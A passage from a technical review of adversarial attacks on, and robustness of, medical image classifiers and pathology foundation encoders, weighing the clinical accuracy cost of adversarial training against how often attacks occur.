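The chest X-ray result is worse than the fooling rate suggests. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, and after retraining, the pattern made the network classify most images as normal. A network that classifies every image as normal has a fooling rate of about 50%, so the pattern could still hide most cases of pneumonia. Even on OCT scans, the retrained network misdiagnosed about 40% of normal retinas under attack.

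Retraining worked best where the pattern was smallest. The three tasks differ in many other ways, but a further experiment also suggests that size matters. Hirano and colleagues built patterns that push every image towards one chosen diagnosis, and for chest X-rays and skin lesions these were half as large as before. For chest X-rays, retraining cut the patterns' success rate from about 95% to about 50%, which is also the rate without an attack. For skin lesions, the rate fell from about 95% to 30%, compared with 10% without an attack.

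Retraining didn't affect accuracy on clean images. Training on ten patterns at a time is much narrower than generating new attacks throughout training, which worked for Balli and colleagues on CT. The min-max objective is also supposed to cover universal patterns that stay within a pixel budget. Hirano and colleagues therefore show that their form of retraining is often inadequate, even against the kind of attack it used. They didn't test whether a network trained with PGD would resist universal patterns.

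### Larger budgets on cancer images

An oncology study used VGG16 networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. Accuracy on unaltered images was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 93.6% for MRI. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.004 reduced these figures to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%, while a CIFAR-10 network still scored 71.9% at the same budget.

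The researchers then trained each network on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with PGD. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI, but the benefit shrank as the maximum perturbation allowed in testing grew. Raising the maximum used in training helped up to a point, beyond which the networks failed to learn and performed poorly on both clean and attacked images.

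One would expect this result from a network that resists changes up to a certain size. It gives little information about unfamiliar attacks, because the three attacks in the study (FGSM, BIM and PGD) all follow the gradient of the same loss. The budget of 0.004 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rescaled pixel values to have a variance of 1. If they measured the budget on that scale, it was at most half of an 8-bit step.

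### Diffusion-generated chest X-rays

An attacker can also ignore the pixel budget and require only that the result look like a real scan. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* with Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt. They converted a real X-ray into the generator's compact internal code, added noise, and had the generator rebuild the image from a prompt containing an invented word. They then adjusted the prompt's numerical representation until the rebuilt X-ray misled the diagnostic network, without changing the generator or the diagnostic network.

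In the multi-disease task, this lowered the AUC of three networks from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. In a two-class task, recognising atelectasis, a DenseNet's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.389. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the two-class images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones.

The defences did little to restore performance. One network had an AUC of 0.799 on clean images and 0.444 under the diffusion attack. JPEG compression raised the AUC under that attack only to 0.465, and retraining with 75% attacked images raised it to 0.536, barely better than guessing. The same retraining raised the AUC under PGD from 0.496 to 0.599. Pal and colleagues made the attacked images in advance and added them to the training set, again a weaker method than generating new attacks throughout training.

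The claim that the diffusion attack is stronger than PGD is less well supported. In the atelectasis task, PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, less than single-step FGSM did, even though the PGD images had visible noise. PGD at 1/255 completely defeated Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray network, so Pal and colleagues probably tuned their PGD attack poorly.

Pal and colleagues also don't report the AUC on X-rays rebuilt with a neutral prompt. This control is important because passing an X-ray through the generator can blur or alter fine detail even when nobody is trying to fool the network. Lost detail alone would push the AUC towards 0.5. It wouldn't explain a fall to 0.389, where the network ranks healthy patients above sick ones more often than not, so the prompt must have had some effect there. The multi-disease results are closer to 0.5, so lost detail could explain more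 of the fall in AUC in those tests.

The clinical readings need similar caution. Pal and colleagues call them an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists. The clinician's reading changed for 26.2% of the multi-disease images. If the visible signs of disease changed in these images, the network's new answer may have been correct, in which case the image wouldn't count as an adversarial example. Some changes may also reflect the clinician's inconsistency, which a second reading of the original X-rays would have measured.

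### Perturbations that preserve texture

Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (MIDL 2026). They required attacked images to keep the texture of authentic scans and found that, under this constraint, perturbations consistently failed to mislead the networks meaningfully.

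Mahmoud and colleagues measured texture with the Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which compares standardised measurements of two sets of medical images. A distance of zero means the sets have matching statistics. They represented each perturbation as a sum of wave patterns, like those in JPEG compression, and used a particle swarm to search for combinations that lowered the FRD while raising the network's error. In a particle swarm, many candidate solutions move through the space of possible perturbations, each drawn towards the best ones found so far. Attacks rarely worked when the FRD had to stay at or below 0.05.

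Mahmoud and colleagues see this as an intrinsic limit on adversarial examples, but a failed search can't prove that. Their search used no gradients, so it could have missed perturbations in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. A gradient-based attack with a penalty on the FRD would be a stronger test. A strict limit on the FRD also rules out many ordinary perturbations from the start, because the metric is sensitive to adversarial attacks, as *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) reports.

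The two results concern different limits on the attacker, so they don't necessarily conflict. Pal and colleagues asked whether a clinician would still read the X-ray in the same way, and Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether its measured texture stayed the same. A generator can alter texture in ways that software detects but a clinician ignores. Pal and colleagues report several measures of similarity, but not the FRD. If their images have an FRD well above 0.05, both findings could be correct. A low FRD would mean that the limit Mahmoud and colleagues propose is wrong.

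An attacker has no reason to preserve texture unless the hospital checks for it. Such a check would be a form of detection and would need testing against attackers who know about it. Neither study measures how well a network trained on fresh PGD attacks resists realistic changes to a scan.

### Attack strength behind the main claims

The tests behind the four positions vary greatly in strength. The table lists the strongest test of each main medical result, with perturbation budgets in 8-bit steps.

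| Position | Study | Test | Budget | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Han and colleagues | No AUC under attack for the dual-norm network | – | Accuracy and robustness seem to come from different networks |
| Retrain the network | Balli and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | No fixed limit | Attack succeeded only 52% of the time before retraining |
| Fragile features are useful | Mouton and colleagues | AutoAttack | 4 | Images of only 32 × 32 pixels |
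| Choose the features | Hao and colleagues | PGD | 0.03 | Far less than one step |
| Choose the features | Xiao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 8 | Undefended network still scored 44.5% on tissue |
| Leave the network unchanged | Yao and colleagues (Medical Aegis) | 100-step attack on network and detector | 16 | Attack may have balanced its two goals badly |
| Leave the network unchanged | Xu and colleagues (MedRDF) | 100-step PGD | 8 | Attack apparently ignored the vote |

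Mouton and colleagues' test is the most convincing in the table, because AutoAttack clearly worked on their ordinary networks, while their adversarially trained ones kept most of their accuracy. AutoAttack includes search methods that the training didn't use, which suggests that hardening carries over to other attacks within the same budget, at least on small images. The adversarially trained networks also usually handled accidental distortions better, which is the best sign that hardening helps outside that budget. Medical Aegis faced the largest budget in the table, but its result is weaker evidence because the test may not have worked properly. None of the robustness figures in the table comes from tests with universal patterns or diffusion-generated scans.

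## What hardening costs in clinical accuracy, and when it is worth paying

In the MedMNIST experiments, adversarial training gave the networks real resistance to AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and all the networks had the same design. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) measured the same trade-off on 224 × 224 pixel images, with networks of several sizes.

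### Network size and lost accuracy

Rodriguez and colleagues used three public collections: 5,863 chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), about 17,800 photographs of skin lesions (melanoma or not) and 84,495 retinal OCT scans in four classes. They compared ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers with CBR-LargeT, a plain network of five convolutional layers. All started from random weights.

After ordinary training, the five networks had similar clean accuracy, between 95% and 97.5%, but their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD differed greatly. The budgets in the table are assumed to be in units of 1/255, as in the training settings.

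| Images and attack budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, 1/255 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, 0.1/255 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| OCT, 2/255 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Ma and colleagues blamed oversized networks for the fragility of medical features but never tested a smaller one. These results partly support that explanation, since ResNet-8 did better than the deeper ResNets on all three tasks. But CBR-LargeT is simple only in having few layers. It uses 7 × 7 filters, starting with 32 in the first layer and doubling the number in each later one. These add up to about 8.5 million weights, almost certainly more than a ResNet-8 has, so the number of weights can't explain its lead. The large filters or the pooling after each layer may matter as much as the depth.

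The gap is also the largest available, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose the attack budgets that separated the networks most. Both of their attacks follow the gradient, so the results don't rule out gradient masking in CBR-LargeT. If its lead is real, it is well worth the loss of clean accuracy, which on X-rays was half a point compared with the ResNet-50. Rodriguez and colleagues advise clinics that can't defend a network to choose the smallest one that is accurate enough.

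They then retrained the four ResNets on PGD attacks. The table gives the accuracy afterwards, with the change in clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | X-ray, clean | X-ray, 10/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 1/255 | OCT, clean | OCT, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0% (−3.4) | 82.1% | 88.1% (−7.4) | 82.4% | 78.1% (−17.4) | 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3% (−9.2) | 74.1% | 89.6% (−5.5) | 74.5% | 71.0% (−24.0) | 62.6% |
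| ResNet-32 | 84.9% (−12.5) | 73.0% | 88.0% (−7.1) | 80.0% | 62.8% (−32.3) | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% (−7.0) | 61.1% | 89.6% (−5.6) | 74.9% | 88.7% (−6.5) | 68.0% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 60 points on X-rays, 73 on skin lesions and 46 on OCT scans. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.4 to 32.3 points. This loss had no simple relation to network size, since the smallest network lost least on X-rays and the largest lost least on OCT scans. That may be partly because the perturbation budget used in training was 10/255 for OCT, 3/255 for X-rays and 1/255 for skin lesions. Xie and Yuille also found that deeper networks benefit more from adversarial training.

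Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the retrained network with the best clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. This held in their X-ray and OCT results, but the lower-ranked networks did not keep the same order under attack. On X-rays, the ResNet-50 came second on clean images and last under attack.

These figures are rough. The four ResNets have identical clean accuracies for skin and OCT before retraining, presumably because of a copying error, so the losses for one of those tasks are uncertain. The X-ray networks also stayed surprisingly accurate at more than three times the perturbation budget used in training, which suggests that 20 steps of PGD were too few. On OCT scans, the attacker aimed for the least likely class, which is harder than causing any error.

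Adversarial training with smaller perturbations can reduce accuracy much less. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, training at 0.0015 lowered the AUC for classifying kidney cancers only from 0.960 to 0.954. Under PGD attacks at three strengths, the AUC was still 0.951, 0.944 and 0.932. In a second task, where the original network performed worse, the clean AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.754. The researchers also attacked a network with dual normalisation, a test missing from Han and colleagues' results. It resisted the attacks well, but no better than the network with plain adversarial training, and its clean AUC was slightly lower, at 0.946.

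### Combining attacks with image augmentation

Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, for instance with a different contrast, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combine it with adversarial training in a method they call RTDA:

min E [ ℓ(h(x + δ*), y) + λ · JSD( h(x), h(g(x)), h(x + δ*) ) ]

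The first term is the loss on the attacked image x + δ*. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare the network's probabilities for the clean image, an augmented copy g(x) and the attacked image. The JSD is the mean KL divergence of the three sets of probabilities from their average. If the network gives disease a probability of 90% on the clean and augmented images but 30% on the attacked one, the average is 70% and the JSD is 0.19. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, used the clean image in the first term, which preserved clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat.

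Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested RTDA on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They used the Brier score to measure performance after a contrast change. This score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer, so lower is better.

On X-rays, none of the methods that trained on attacked images lost clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training was 3–5 points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks, but it performed poorly at high contrast. Only RTDA combined good resistance to attacks with a low Brier score on both clean and high-contrast X-rays. On mammograms, RTDA resisted most attacks better than every other method and kept its clean accuracy. On ultrasound, RTDA lost some clean accuracy but still scored above 70% under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. RobustAugMix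 handled the contrast changes better.

RTDA is therefore a plausible way to reduce the loss of accuracy, but the test on shifted images was easy. The training images had included the same kinds of contrast change, so the results don't show how well the network would work on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The attacks on mammograms also look weak, because the ordinary network stayed above 50% until the attack was more than 30 times the size used for training. Experiments that varied only image size mostly found that high-resolution images are easier to attack, although Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest they are harder.

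### Rare diseases

Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a rare disease. DermaMNIST has 10,015 pictures of skin lesions in seven classes, and the largest class, ordinary moles, has about 59 times as many pictures as the smallest. A network that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each class, would be only 14%.

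In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this collection with a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES, the method behind the MedMNIST results, reached a balanced accuracy of 18.9% on clean images, barely better than always giving the same answer, and 10.5% under AutoAttack. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy TRADES lost.

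Another method, AT-BSL, did much better because it corrects for the size of each class. During training it replaces the softmax probability of the right class with

n_y^τ exp(l_y) / Σᵢ nᵢ^τ exp(lᵢ)

where lᵢ is the score for class i, nᵢ is the number of training images in that class, and τ sets the strength of the correction. The formula gives common classes a head start, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare ones to make up for it. In use, the head start disappears and the higher scores remain. AT-BSL reached 48.6% on clean images and 21.0% under AutoAttack.

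Wang and colleagues' own method trains on clean images first, then switches to attacked images with a loss that counts every class equally and puts extra weight on classes that are hard for the network to classify. It scored 48.4% and 21.7%, about the same as AT-BSL. Ignoring the class imbalance can therefore account for much of the accuracy that hardening appears to lose on rare diseases. But neither method would be usable in a clinic, and results for the two rarest classes varied widely under every method.

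Imbalance is only one cause. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) finds that adversarial training widens the differences between classes even when all classes have the same number of images, and *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports serious gaps in both clean and robust accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists several proposed explanations, including that some classes are harder to learn and that pretraining can leave a network with biased features. It also describes the reverse conflict, in which giving an underrepresented group more influence in training can move its images closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier to attack.

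### Patient groups

Ordinary medical networks already do worse for some patients. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) tested skin disease networks on a collection with more dark skin and uncommon diseases, and AUCs fell by 29–40% from the original results. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that for diabetic eye disease and other retinopathy, the share of missed cases differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, and by 3 points between the sexes.

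It is unknown whether hardening widens these gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues and Han and colleagues all report results by disease or image type, not by age, sex or skin tone. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) calls for testing robustness and subgroup reliability together but doesn't do so. The class gaps on everyday pictures are a reason to expect harm to small patient groups, which resemble rare classes. But the analogy may fail because networks are trained to predict diseases and usually not patient groups.

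Hardening might even narrow some gaps in error rate between demographic groups. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation reduced these gaps on chest X-rays by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The researchers had suspected that networks use signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Adversarial training could suppress those signs too if they are non-robust features, but not if they are robust, like the ink marks in skin photographs.

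Breaking results down by age and sex may not be enough to find the patients harmed by hardening. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to search 223,228 chest X-rays for groups on which a network did unusually well or badly. The network's accuracy at recognising an enlarged heart ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded patient information. Running the same search before and after hardening would show which patients the network diagnoses less accurately as a result.

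### Missed cancers per 10,000 people

AUC can also hide a loss, because it covers every threshold and a clinic uses only one. Two networks with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers at the threshold in use. Han and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising (1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)², where sensitivity is the share of sick patients the network flags and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. This formula gives equal weight to missed disease and false alarms, which few screening programmes would do.

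Suppose a network reads mammograms from 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 45 of the cancers and misses 5. If hardening lowers sensitivity to 86% and leaves specificity the same, the network misses 7 cancers, two more than before. Overall accuracy falls only from 90.00% to 89.98%, because 9,950 of the women do not have cancer.

The programme could lower the threshold until the network flags 45 cancers again. If this lowers specificity by four percentage points, another 398 healthy women would receive a false alarm. A radiologist acting as second reader, who finds half the cancers that the network misses, would reduce the extra missed cancers from two to one.

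The extra misses may also be concentrated in one kind of cancer. Suppose 15 of the 50 cancers show only as microcalcifications, the specks for which Makino and colleagues found fine detail indispensable. If both extra misses are among these 15, sensitivity for them falls by 13 percentage points, while sensitivity for the other 35 stays the same.

### Corrupted images and another hospital's X-rays

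Two findings about distribution shift seem to conflict. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary networks on corrupted images in four of the five MedMNIST datasets, but Han and colleagues' networks did slightly worse than ordinary ones on another institution's X-rays for some conditions.

The type of shift probably explains part of this. An attacker can move a roughly linear feature by ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the feature's gradient on pixel j. Han and colleagues show that adversarial training shrinks the same sum calculated from the gradient of the loss. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ typically moves the feature by σ√(Σⱼgⱼ²). The square root is never larger than Σⱼ|gⱼ|, so shrinking the sum also limits the effect of noise.

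A change of contrast instead moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the average brightness m, so the feature moves by c Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ − m), where c is the relative change in contrast. This sum is the feature's response to the picture itself, so a network can't shrink it without losing the information in the feature. The pixel changes are also larger than those used in training. Raising the contrast by 20% moves a pixel that is 0.3 brighter than average by 0.06, or about 15 brightness steps, whereas Han and colleagues trained with 1.3 steps and Mouton and colleagues with 4.

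Han and colleagues say the difference in pixel brightness between the two X-ray collections is a likely cause of their result, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' networks were still sensitive to contrast after plain adversarial training. The MedMNIST test averages results for contrast changes with those for noise, blur and compression, so gains on some corruptions could outweigh losses on others. A new hospital also has different patients and labelling habits, which image corruptions don't imitate.

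The training recipe probably matters just as much. Han and colleagues randomly varied the contrast and brightness of their training images, so even their ordinary network had learned to cope with such changes. Mouton and colleagues tried augmentation only for the networks trained on non-robust features, so their ordinary networks had apparently seen no altered images, which made them easier to outperform. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), which introduced the corruptions, also offers them as augmentation and reports better robustness without adversarial training.

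Dual normalisation may explain why Han and colleagues' loss of accuracy was so small. If their AUCs come from the clean path, as several details suggest, the external test involved little hardening. But dual normalisation can't explain why there was any loss, since the adversarially trained network with a single normalisation did even worse.

The other cause Han and colleagues suggest, a shortage of images, is a weaker explanation. They trained on 191,027 X-rays, while PathMNIST showed a large gain with only 89,996 training images. This comparison is inconclusive because larger images may need more data. Han and colleagues also varied the amount of data only when testing on CheXpert itself, so we don't know whether more X-rays would close the gap at another institution.

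The effect of image size is harder to judge because nobody has repeated either experiment at the other's resolution. Shrinking a scan to 32 pixels a side removes much of the detail that could differ between scanners. The kind of image may matter too, since the one MedMNIST dataset on which hardening didn't help with corruptions consists of chest X-rays. Applying the corruptions to Han and colleagues' published networks would separate the type of shift from most of the other explanations.

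### The break-even share of attacked images

Whether the lost accuracy is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered. Let C₀ and R₀ be the ordinary network's clean and robust accuracy, and C₁ and R₁ those of the hardened one. Their expected accuracies are

ordinary: (1 − q)C₀ + qR₀

hardened: (1 − q)C₁ + qR₁

Write ΔC = C₀ − C₁ for the clean accuracy lost and ΔR = R₁ − R₀ for the robust accuracy gained. The hardened network is better when qΔR > (1 − q)ΔC, which means when q is greater than

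q* = ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

On PathMNIST, hardening lowered clean accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, a loss (ΔC) of 12.47 points, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from about 0% to 57.45%. The break-even share of attacked images, q*, is therefore 12.47/(12.47 + 57.45), or 17.8%. Hardening improves expected accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about one image in six.

| Task and network | ΔC, points | ΔR, points | q* |
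|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 12.5 | 57.5 | 17.8% |
| OctMNIST | 10.3 | 59.0 | 14.9% |
| X-ray, ResNet-8 | 3.4 | 67–82 | 4–5% |
| X-ray, ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 60–61 | 10% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 73–75 | 7% |
| OCT, ResNet-32 | 32.3 | 46–57 | 36–41% |

The last four rows use Rodriguez and colleagues' results. They give ranges because the paper shows the ordinary networks' accuracy at those budgets only in charts. The limits of each range come from other figures in the paper. If better attacks lowered the hardened networks' scores, ΔR would shrink and every break-even share would rise.

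If attackers alter one image in a thousand, hardening the PathMNIST network lowers expected accuracy by 12.4 points. At that rate, hardening would raise expected accuracy only if it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 0.06 points. No medical study has measured a loss that small with any confidence.

### When some errors do more harm

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that an error on an attacked image does k times as much harm as one on a clean image. The break-even share becomes

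q* = ΔC / (ΔC + kΔR)

For PathMNIST, q* falls to 2.1% when k = 10 and to 0.2% when k = 100. If attackers alter one image in a thousand, k must exceed about 217 before hardening is worthwhile.

The value of k can also be below 1, as when an attack supports a false insurance claim and costs money, while an ordinary error can leave a cancer untreated. If the attack does a tenth as much harm as the average clean error (k = 0.1), q* rises to 68%. An attack meant to hide a tumour does about as much harm to that patient as an accidental miss, so k would be near 1 for missed tumours. A higher value makes sense when one attacker can affect many decisions at once, as in a drug trial.

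The attack rate isn't fixed either. A weak network may attract attackers, and hardening it may deter them. If so, using the current attack rate would undervalue hardening, because it would leave out the benefit of deterred attacks.

### Motives and real cases

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that health care gives many people a reason to attack such systems. Providers can gain from billing for unnecessary procedures, and insurers spend heavily checking their claims. A company could profit if software that measures a drug trial's results overstated the improvement. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They stress that a user who submits an image can manipulate the output without changing the training data or the deployed network.

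*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, gives three technical reasons why medical image networks are vulnerable. Experts often disagree about borderline scans, so a wrong answer is hard to prove. Medical images are highly standardised, so an attack doesn't have to work under different lighting or positions. Many networks also share a few common designs, which helps an attacker who has to develop the attack on a substitute network.

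These accounts give reasons to expect attacks, but none includes a confirmed case in which someone used an adversarial perturbation against a diagnostic network in a clinic. The $272 billion covers fraud of every kind, and the review describes Finlayson and colleagues' eye-care example as hypothetical. Han and colleagues wrote in 2021 only that such attackers were likely to arise. Undetected attacks would go unrecorded, so the true rate is uncertain, but nothing suggests that it approaches one image in six.

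More recent reports concern a different kind of fraud. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes health insurers building up AI defences against synthetic fraud. Someone who can fabricate a record, or attach another patient's scan to a claim, doesn't need an adversarial example. A hardened network would correctly diagnose the other patient's scan, and the fraud would succeed.

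Attack rates could still be high for some uses. If fraudsters had altered a fifth of the scans submitted with one type of insurance claim, even the PathMNIST network would be worth hardening to check those claims. Insurers could use the hardened network while hospitals kept the more accurate one for diagnosis.

### Probabilistic robustness

When attacks are rare, a clinic may care more about accidental changes to its images. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose measuring how often random changes cause an error instead of whether the worst change does. For an image x with diagnosis y, they define

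R(x, γ) = E[ 1{h(x + δ) = y} ], with δ drawn at random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

The bracket is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, so R is the chance of a correct diagnosis after a random change of size γ or less. The evaluator chooses how to sample the changes, for instance to imitate a badly focused microscope.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary networks on PathMNIST. A ResNet-18 with 90.7% clean accuracy had a probabilistic robustness of 77.0% under changes of colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

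Accuracy under random changes is a suitable measure of robustness to accidental changes, such as those a microscope introduces, because they aren't chosen to do the most harm. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, so a network can be right after 99.9% of random changes and still fail under every attack. *Extending ZACH-ViT* reports a network that scored 0.523 on clean PathMNIST images and 0.501 on corrupted ones, but no network in its comparison withstood FGSM or PGD. Randomised smoothing connects the two kinds of robustness, because its guarantee against attacks is based on how consistently the network classifies an image under random noise.

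The break-even formula also applies to accidental image corruption if ΔR is the accuracy gained on corrupted images. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 20.9 percentage points on corrupted PathMNIST images and by 33.2 on corrupted OctMNIST images. Hardening would therefore be worthwhile if more than 37% of tissue images, or 24% of OCT scans, were as degraded as those in the test. A clinic with old equipment might conceivably have that many degraded images, but it should first try adding similar distortions to the images used in ordinary training.

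## Whether large pretrained medical encoders change the trade-off

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained for one task on one collection of images. Many newer diagnostic tools instead share a large encoder, often called a foundation model, that has learned general features from a vast number of images, mostly without labels. In pathology, the encoder turns each tile, a small square of a digitised tissue slide, into a list of features. A hospital or company then trains a small classifier on those features for its own task, often with the encoder frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed.

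Sharing an encoder could greatly reduce the training needed for robustness, because hardening the encoder once might protect every tool built on it. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) call this aim "tune once, defend all" in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. But an attack that distorts the encoder's features also affects every classifier that relies on them.

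### A shared weakness

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, designed a single noise pattern to attack UNI2-h, a pathology encoder, and added it to image tiles of bowel tissue. A classifier using UNI2-h's features then labelled 12.27% of the tiles correctly, compared with about 11% for guessing among the nine tissue types. The same pattern also reduced accuracy with encoders not used to design it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

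The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 20 brightness steps, more than in the hardest test of Medical Aegis. The tiles also came from NCT-CRC-HE, the collection with known faults in colour and compression. On six tumour types from another collection, the pattern reduced accuracy by only about 20%.

Much smaller changes are enough when the attacker can tailor them to each image. In *THUNDER*, a benchmark for pathology encoders, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) ran PGD against 23 encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. The attack budget was 0.0015, less than half an 8-bit brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. F1, a score that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms, dropped by 33.6 points for Virchow2, the most resistant encoder, and by 69.3 points for MUSK, one of the least resistant. Pretraining on a huge collection therefore doesn't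 make features hard to change.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can retrain the whole encoder, add small trainable modules to it, or train only the final layers that turn its features into a diagnosis.

Training only the final layers takes the least compute, but it limits how robust the network can become because an attacker can still change the encoder's features as much as before. The new layers can only rely less on the features that change most. If an attack gives a diseased scan the same features as a healthy one, no final layer can distinguish them.

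The usual small module is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W has 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have 65,536 weights, a sixteenth as many. LoRA can change features at every depth of the encoder, but only in a limited number of directions.

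Retraining every weight gives the most freedom but also the greatest risk of damaging what the encoder has learned. Gen-AF, an earlier defence for pretrained encoders cited by Lei and colleagues, raised robust accuracy on everyday pictures from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. By the break-even formula, this trade-off is worthwhile only if attackers have altered more than a third of the images.

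Their own method combines two hardened encoders with a third network trained on clean local images, and favours whichever is most confident. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, from 93.3% to 93.6%. On pictures of house numbers it rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, but much of that gain probably came from the network trained on house numbers. Each task needs its own local network, so the method only partly removes the need to tune for each task. The attacks were also generated using the public encoders. An attacker who knew the whole design could try to make the undefended local network confident in a wrong answer, much as an attacker could target the clean path of a network with dual normalisation.

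When a shared encoder changes, classifiers trained on its old features may not suit the new ones, so each developer may have to refit and retest their classifier. Regulators could treat each refitted tool as a changed device.

### Features that record the hospital

Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and pretrained encoders pick up these differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced a robustness index to measure this effect. They found that the encoders' features grouped images by hospital more strongly than by tissue or cancer type.

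The index looks at each tile's nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar features. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the current formula:

RI = Σᵢ SOᵢ / Σᵢ (SOᵢ + OSᵢ)

For tile i, SOᵢ counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, and OSᵢ counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile has 11 nearest neighbours: four tumour tiles from other hospitals, six healthy tiles from its own hospital, and one tumour tile from its own hospital. The last one doesn't count, because it could be close due to its class or its hospital, so this tile alone would give an index of 4/10, or 0.4. An index of 1 means that tissue class always outweighs the hospital.

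In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that fine-tuning raised the index for all ten pathology encoders they tried, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. The gain was large for Phikon-v2, which rose from 0.47 to 0.81. They ran a clustering algorithm, without labels, on its features for lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Some tiles showed spread of breast cancer and others did not. They compared the resulting groups with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

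| Phikon-v2 | Agreement with hospital | Agreement with tissue class |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Before fine-tuning, the features grouped tiles by where they came from, and afterwards by whether they contained cancer. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner had clustered together, so much of the difference between hospitals was probably due to the scanner. None of the five hospitals contributed images to the fine-tuning, which makes the result more convincing.

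### Better benchmark scores

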